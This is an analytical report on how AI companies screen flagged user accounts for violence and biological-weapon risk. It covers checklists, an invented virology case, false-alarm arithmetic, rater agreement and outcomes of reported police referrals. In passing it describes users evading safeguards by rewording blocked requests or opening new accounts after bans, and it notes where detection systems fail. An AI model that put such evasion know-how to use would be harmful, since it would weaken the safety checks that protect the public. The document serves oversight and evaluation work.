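The rules will sometimes produce a bad result, and a senior reviewer may then override them if they give written reasons. Statements that a company has named in advance as decisive are placed directly in the top row.

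### Urgent danger and slower threats

Filling in 14 items takes too long if someone may die tonight. The reviewer therefore calls the police if only three conditions are met: somebody's life is in danger, the harm could happen within days, and no ordinary explanation plainly fits. Both raters complete the checklist afterwards. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) will disclose user data in response to a government request without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury.

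Deciding quickly to call the police doesn't help if nobody knows whom to call. O'Leary promised Canadian ministers that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with the country's police, and other companies could do the same before they need them. They should also measure the delay between the worrying message and the call. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* mentions a finding by the non-profit Common Sense Media that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Referrals to the police could fail in the same way.

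A plan to make a pathogen more dangerous might continue for years and become imminent only in its last week. OpenAI's test for violence requires an imminent and credible risk, so a company that applied it literally to such a plan would have nothing to report until it was probably too late. The slower route therefore has no timing requirement, but it needs more evidence on everything else.

There is also time to consult outside biologists and to choose the right authority, since local police may not know what to do with a virology project. The company can ask that authority whether an immediate ban would help. A banned user learns that he has been noticed and may return under a new identity, as the platform operator in Anthropic's first biology case did. Quietly blocking the dangerous help for a few days may be better, provided the block works.

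### A biology account, from flag to decision

The following case is invented. A company's biology classifier blocks a request for help planning an experiment that could make an animal virus more dangerous. A reviewer first checks for urgent danger. The user has threatened nobody and the experiment would take months, so the case goes to two raters, a biologist and a former police investigator.

The account is six weeks old and has about 600 messages. The user claims to develop animal vaccines at a small company, and most of the messages are about statistics and editing. Some of the data evidently come from real samples. After the block, the user reworded the request once and then went back to other work.

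The user's email address belongs to the company, which appears in the official business register. Nobody has confirmed the user's job, the project, or whether the laboratory has approval for it. In one message, the user told the model to leave the virus's name out of a summary.

The raters work separately. Each cell gives presence, then relevance.

| Item | Biologist | Investigator | What they saw |
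|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Absent, low | Absent, low | Nothing in the history |
| Named target | Absent, low | Absent, low | Nothing in the history |
| Hidden purpose | Partly, low | Present, high | The virus's name left out |
| Evasion | Partly, low | Partly, low | One reworded request |
| Skill | Present, high | Present, high | The work of an experienced virologist |
| Means | Present, high | Present, high | Results from real samples |
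| Action | Partly, moderate | Partly, moderate | Related laboratory work |
| Missing piece | Absent, low | Partly, moderate | Some help with study design |
| Whole project | Partly, moderate | Partly, moderate | Some parts of the blocked experiment |
| Severity | Present, high | Present, high | A possible outbreak |
| Timing | Absent, low | Absent, low | Months of work remain |
| Full explanation | Present, high | Partly, moderate | Vaccine development |
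| Outside confirmation | Partly, high | Partly, high | A real company, an unconfirmed project |
| Matching activity | Present, moderate | Present, moderate | Six weeks of vaccine work |

Both raters give the lack of stated intent low relevance, because a professional with bad intentions would be unlikely to announce them.

The biologist wants to close the case and the investigator wants to ban the user. They agree on whether 11 of the 14 items are present. But the biologist's own ratings lead to a restriction, because Severity is present, the model has helped with parts of the project, and nobody has confirmed what the work is. The investigator's ratings lead to a ban because he considers Hidden purpose present and highly relevant.

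The choice between a restriction and a ban therefore depends on one message, and on an item that no study supports. The raters reread the message instead of compromising on a rating. The summary was for investors, and on the same day the user had written an internal report that named the virus and described the planned changes in full. The user was keeping a commercial secret from outsiders, which matches the anchor for "partly", so the investigator changes his rating to partly present with low relevance.

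A second biologist reads the answers about study design and concludes that they saved the user time but solved nothing the user couldn't have solved alone. Both raters settle on "partly" for Missing piece. They still disagree about Full explanation, because the investigator doesn't see why such a small company would take on this experiment. That disagreement no longer affects the outcome, so they record it and restrict the account. Their written reason reads:

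> The user has the skill and materials for work that could cause a severe outbreak, and our model has helped with parts of it. Vaccine development probably explains this, though one of us doubts that it explains everything. We found no sign of intent to harm anyone, but nobody has confirmed the project or the laboratory's approval. We will block help with this kind of experiment until somebody does, and review the case in 14 days. We would change our decision if the user's claim about their employer turned out to be false.

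The restriction withholds this model's help with one experiment for two weeks, whether the user is harmless or dangerous. A dangerous user could turn to another chatbot for that help.

The company then invites the user to apply for verified access, which involves confirmation from the employer. Phoning the employer might be quicker, but it would reveal that the user is under suspicion and could get an innocent person fired.

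### When one fact changes

Everything now depends on the employer's answer.

| Employer's answer | Ratings that change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | None | Restrict, and review again |
| Confirms the user, the project and the laboratory's approval | Outside confirmation and Full explanation become present | Close, with verified access |
| Has never heard of the user | Outside confirmation and Full explanation become absent, and Hidden purpose becomes present with high relevance | Refer by the slower route |

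In the last case, the user's messages are the same as before, but the user lied about being a vaccine developer and nobody can identify their real laboratory. The skill and the samples had looked like signs of vaccine work, but that explanation no longer holds. Severity, Means and Hidden purpose are all present and no ordinary explanation remains, so the case meets the requirements for the slower route. The company would keep blocking the dangerous help, contact the authority and then ban the account.

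One false claim has changed three ratings, and a points system would have counted it three times. The overlap does less damage here because each rating is a condition for an outcome, but it makes the claim very important to check. The user might be a contractor whom the personnel department doesn't know, or the person who replied might not have been allowed to discuss the project. Before reporting anyone, a reviewer should check the claim with someone who runs the laboratory, using contact details from a public source.

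Confirmation also has to cover the project, because someone with a real job at a credible institution may still be doing dangerous work.

### Six questions for a system card

The checklist is for judging accounts, but someone reading a developer's system card has to judge a model, usually from a few pages of test results. The questions below are a shortened version of the STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

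| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What harm, and what kind of user, does the test stand for? | A named threat and a sample question | "Biology risk" in general |
| What result would have changed the conclusion? | A cutoff fixed before the test | No cutoff, or one chosen afterwards |
| Did the testers get the model's best performance? | The version tested, the methods used, and results with safeguards off | A low score with safeguards on |
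| How did people do on the same test? | Experts or novices with a described background and comparable conditions | "Above human average" |
| How certain is the score? | The number of runs and a range | One figure from an unknown number of runs |
| Who disagreed, and how long did they have before release? | A description of the dispute and the time allowed | No mention of either |

Safeguards make a low score hard to interpret. If a model refuses most of the questions, the score measures its refusals, and the model may be able to do far more than the score suggests if somebody finds a way past them. A reader needs results from the model without safeguards to judge what it can do, and a separate test of the safeguards to judge how much of that capability the public can access.

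Comparisons between system cards can mislead too. McCaslin and colleagues mention a test of laboratory protocols that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its report on o3. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who compared o3's score with an older model's multiple-choice score would underestimate the improvement.

The question about cutoffs is probably the most useful of the six. Anthropic's expert trials of Claude Mythos 5.2 do badly on it because readers have no cutoff for the feasibility scores.

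STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so a developer could answer all six questions fully about a poor test. Its first version deals mainly with question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology and gives only preliminary guidance on trials that involve people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three came out before STREAM existed, so any gaps in them don't mean the developers broke a commitment to follow it.

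Some checklist answers would be dangerous to publish, such as one that includes a sample question about a real pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether the developer left the details out for safety or because it had nothing good to report.

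## Testing the checklist and finding its errors

A checklist that works well on one file can still do badly across a whole service, because nearly all of the users are harmless.

### False alarms across a whole service

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 100 million users, and 100 of them are dangerous. Its detector flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then read every flagged account and keep the flag on 80% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

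| Stage | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Kept after review | 72 | about 1,000 | 72/1,072 = 6.7% |

The detector has a likelihood ratio of 900 and the reviewers have one of 80, compared with about 1.4 for a moderate or high rating on a typical violence risk assessment tool. Together, the detector and reviewers multiply the odds of danger by 72,000, but 14 of every 15 accounts remaining after both steps still belong to harmless people.

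Under the invented costs used earlier, a ban made sense when the chance that an account was dangerous was above 9%, and a police referral made sense above 20%. Of these 1,072 accounts, 72 are dangerous, or about 7%, which is below both thresholds. If the company referred them all, police would visit about 14 harmless people for each dangerous one. To reach 20%, reviewers would have to cut the harmless accounts from 1,000 to 288 while keeping all 72 dangerous ones. A deeper investigation might do that, but each extra stage can also lose dangerous users, in addition to the 10 the detector missed and the 18 the reviewers dismissed.

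Improving the detector helps more than improving the reviewers by the same factor. Halving the false-alarm rate of either would raise the final share to 12.6%, but halving the detector's would also halve the number of files reviewers have to read. At ten minutes a file, 100,000 flagged files would take about ten people a year to read.

A test with too few harmless cases can make a detector's flags look more reliable than they are. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, estimate that a public library of Python code holds about 73 safe packages for every malicious one. To save computing costs, they tested language models on about ten safe packages for every malicious one. If a detector caught 95% of malicious packages and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, about 66% of its flags would be correct in the test,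 but only 21% in the real library.

### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

Agreement between raters is the cheapest thing to test. Two reviewers rate the same files separately, and the company calculates Cohen's kappa for each item:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two reviewers each mark "Named target" as present in 10 of 100 files, but only four files are marked by both. They agree on 88 files, because both mark it absent in 84. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. The company should also check whether reviewers agree on the final outcome. In the biology case, the raters agreed on the presence of 11 of 14 items but would still have taken different actions.

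To test the checklist on past cases, reviewers use it to rate old files without knowing how the cases ended. The harmless files should come from flagged accounts, since attackers are too easy to tell apart from ordinary users. Confirmed attackers will be scarce, so the results will be imprecise. If reviewers using the checklist catch nine out of ten attackers, its true detection rate could be from about 56% to nearly 100%.

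To check calibration, reviewers have to write down a probability as well as an outcome. If they give each of 200 referred users a 20% chance of being dangerous and are well calibrated, police should find real danger in about 40 cases, and the number should rarely fall outside 29 to 51 by chance. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer who gave everyone the average probability would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish dangerous users from harmless ones.

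The hardest test uses new cases. The company fixes the rules, has reviewers record their ratings before anyone knows the outcome, and checks what happened three and twelve months later. At first the ratings shouldn't affect decisions, so that a bad checklist does no damage. To find attackers the detector missed, it is far easier to start from known attacks and check whether the attacker had an account than to search unflagged accounts. In the invented service, someone would have to review roughly ten million unflagged accounts to find one of the ten missed attackers.

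### A rough trial on reported cases

Four cases reported in the press provide a small test of the checklist. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes three, and The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* describes the fourth. The table below lists anything the press did not report as "not known".

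| Case | Reported facts | Outcome under the checklist | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Days of gun violence scenes, reportedly a real mall | Ban at most | Eight people killed |
| Florida, September 2026 | Threat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, then mention of a new gun | Refer, if no ordinary explanation fits | Felony charge |
| San Francisco, August 2026 | Threat to Anthropic's chief executive and a claim to have bought a rifle | Ban | No arrest or charge |
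| Florida, March 2026 | Talk of killing an ex-girlfriend | Ban | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Namyangju, South Korea, November 2026 | Threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Ban at most | Police found nothing hazardous |

The trial exposes two faults. The rules wrongly impose only a ban on a user who threatens to kill one named person and claims to have a gun but gives no date, because the slower referral route requires a possible catastrophe. A better rule would refer the user whenever Stated intent, Named target and Means are all present with high relevance and no ordinary explanation fits.

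The checklist also treats Tumbler Ridge and Namyangju almost alike. In both, the user reportedly had a real target and nobody knew whether he or she had a weapon. One reported difference is that the Tumbler Ridge user described violence over several days, while the Namyangju user made his threat in a single afternoon. The checklist has no item for repeatedly returning to the subject, and it should probably have one.

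These repairs need testing on other cases, because they fit five cases whose outcomes were already known. An arrest or a guilty plea also doesn't show that someone would have carried out a threat.

### AI raters

An AI model can read far more files than a person can. In 2025, Acklin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o a guide to TRAP-18, the checklist for lone attackers, and 2,850 words of anonymised material about one real man. ChatGPT rated the material in less than two minutes, while two trained people needed 2.5 and 3 hours.

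| Kappa between | Warning behaviours | Longer-standing characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT and the first person | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT and the second person | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Five repeat runs of ChatGPT | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The perfect scores cover only eight judgements about one man. In repeat runs on the same material, ChatGPT changed its answers on fixation, identification and last resort. It rated two other warning behaviours as present every time, so he would have needed active management whichever run an assessor used. When the researchers reworded one confusing item, ChatGPT's answer on it then matched the first person's, but its answers on two other items changed and its overall agreement with that person fell to 0.48.

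The man had a severe paranoid psychosis and no ideological motive, so he was a poor fit for a terrorism assessment tool. The researchers also told ChatGPT to rate an item as absent if the evidence was unclear, so missing information could make the risk seem lower. They present the study as exploratory and want people to keep control of the assessment.

Later work uses newer models and more text, though on other problems. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini 3 model to label 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The 28 labels covered signs such as delusional and suicidal thinking. On a sample of 560 annotations, the model's agreement with the researchers (0.566) was close to their agreement with each other (0.613). But the model labeled each message with only the previous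 three as context, so it could not have detected a change over several weeks. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, so the study can't show how often the labels would fit other users.

Agreement with people also doesn't show that a model is accurate, since both can make the same mistake. Ryan and colleagues checked 13 models against known answers. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones, and they were worse at explaining why a package was malicious. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 for naming the general type of behaviour and 0.48 for naming the specific indicator. The models also sometimes reported indicators that weren't there. Most were fairly small open models, and the only proprietary one was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so current models may do better.

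It is therefore reasonable to use an AI rater to decide which files people read first, provided a person checks every passage it cites. No one appears to have published a test of a current frontier model using a violence risk assessment tool on cases with known outcomes.

### How the indicators can fail

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The checklist was built only from attackers | It fits known attackers, but also many harmless accounts once somebody tries it on them |
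| Bans hide outcomes | Most banned users' files end in "unknown" |
| A sign becomes common | Flags rise and confirmed cases don't |
| Users adapt | Attackers identified in other ways turn out to have had clean accounts |
| Flags fall unfairly on one group | Its harmless members get flagged more often than other harmless users |
| Reviewers protect themselves | Referrals jump after a lawsuit, and police find danger in a smaller share of them |

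The first failure is hard to rule out without harmless accounts for comparison, which the ARiES study lacked.

Bans create a different gap in the data, because the company stops seeing what the user does but doesn't necessarily stop the user. Harrison Dupré writes in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged people with deactivated accounts to open new ones. A company could learn more about whether bans reduce harm by assigning files to reviewers at random. Some reviewers will be stricter than others, and if users assigned to lenient reviewers do no more harm than those assigned to strict ones, the extra bans probably achieved little. The company should exclude urgent cases from this comparison.

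A sign's likelihood ratio can fall because the sign has become common among harmless users or because dangerous users have learned to hide it. Suppose 50% of dangerous hackers and 5% of harmless users let AI agents run a whole operation, for a likelihood ratio of 10. If free software raises those shares to 60% and 30%, the ratio falls to 2. It also falls to 2 if dangerous users hide the practice, so that their share drops to 10% while the harmless share stays at 5%. Reviewers should give the sign less weight in the first case, but in the second they should find out what dangerous users are doing instead. The company can only tell which has happened if it tracks both shares.

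Software can flag people unfairly because it is less accurate in one language or dialect than another. If the false-flag rate were 0.1% in one language and 0.3% in another, ten million harmless speakers of each would produce 10,000 and 30,000 flags. Companies often don't know a user's ethnicity or religion, but they can compare flagging across languages, countries and age groups. If dangerous users are more common in one group, an imperfect detector can't have the same false-flag rate, miss rate and precision in both. The company then has to choose which of these to equalise and explain the choice.

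Managers can most easily detect defensive reporting, a familiar problem in banks, by planting old cases that turned out to be harmless in the queue and checking whether reviewers refer more of them after bad publicity. Reviewers may also be less impartial when the threat is against their own employer, as it was in San Francisco and Namyangju. In those cases, someone outside the company could do the second rating.

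### What happens when the company is wrong

The Namyangju case is one of the clearest reported examples of a referral that led police to someone with no apparent means of carrying out the threat. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026), the man wrote the threat on 24 November and Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately. Korean police came to his flat on 2 December to look for explosives, and local reports said a tactical unit went too. He told them he had been angry at Claude's answers and was swearing at it as a joke. IBTimes UK reports that police were still considering a charge on the day of the search, but The Straits Times reports that they closed the case.

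Eight days would have been much too long if he had been about to attack. If he was not, a tactical unit seems excessive. It is unclear whether Anthropic passed on Claude's replies, which might have made the joke easier to recognise. The Brazilian farmer fared worse, spending 54 days in custody, but nobody outside the case can yet tell whether OpenAI's referral was a mistake.

Critics predicted other harms when OpenAI's policy drew attention in 2025. Al-Sibai collects several of their objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. One is that armed officers may make a mental health crisis worse. She mentions a man whom police killed during a crisis that involved a chatbot, though she doesn't attribute his death to a company's referral. Another is that a person could impersonate someone and type threats to get that person's home raided,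 so a reviewer should check who was using the account before calling the police.

The evidence that users stop seeking help is weaker. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI as saying it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. That should reassure some users, but a person in crisis may not know which cases the company refers, or may express thoughts of harming both themselves and others. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues believed he or she had to kill OpenAI employees, and later died by suicide. No one seems to have measured whether fear of the police keeps people from confiding in chatbots. A company could compare how often users mention suicidal thoughts before and after it publicises its referrals, and an independent survey could ask people what they now avoid typing.

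### What outsiders would need to see

OpenAI's count of over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 covers only one step of a long process, so an outsider would need several other figures to judge whether the company's indicators work.

| Figure | What it would show | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Users, flags, reviews, bans and referrals for the same period | How many people each step filters out | A rounded referral count |
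| What police found after each referral, including nothing | How many referrals were justified | Links to two news reports |
| Known attackers who had accounts, flagged or not | What the system misses | No regular count |
| How often reviewers agree | Whether the result depends on who reads the file | Nothing |
| False flags and successful appeals by language, country and age | Whether errors fall on some groups more than others | Nothing |
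| Dates of changes to the rules | Whether a trend reflects users or the company | Some announcements |

The count also needs a definition. OpenAI's child-safety report for the first half of 2025 says the company may submit several reports about the same user, and that follow-up reports add to the total. If violence referrals work the same way, 200 referrals could involve far fewer than 200 people.

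OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, so it should at least give a fourth-quarter figure to compare with the third-quarter one. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". The company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. Examples that OpenAI picks could show what its reviewers look for, but not how often the reviewers are wrong.

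Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing exact thresholds would help people avoid detection, and a count of one referral in a small country might identify somebody. Neither concern applies to worldwide totals or to the share of referrals in which police found no danger. OpenAI already publishes half-yearly counts of government requests for user data, including 146 requests for account content in the first half of 2026. Anthropic publishes a similar report, but according to Tom's Hardware, that report leaves out the referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

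Even a thorough first edition could not report a full year of outcomes, because twelve months of follow-up on the referrals from July to September 2026 won't be complete until autumn 2027. OpenAI would have to start asking police forces now what became of each case, and store the answers with the ratings its reviewers gave at the time.
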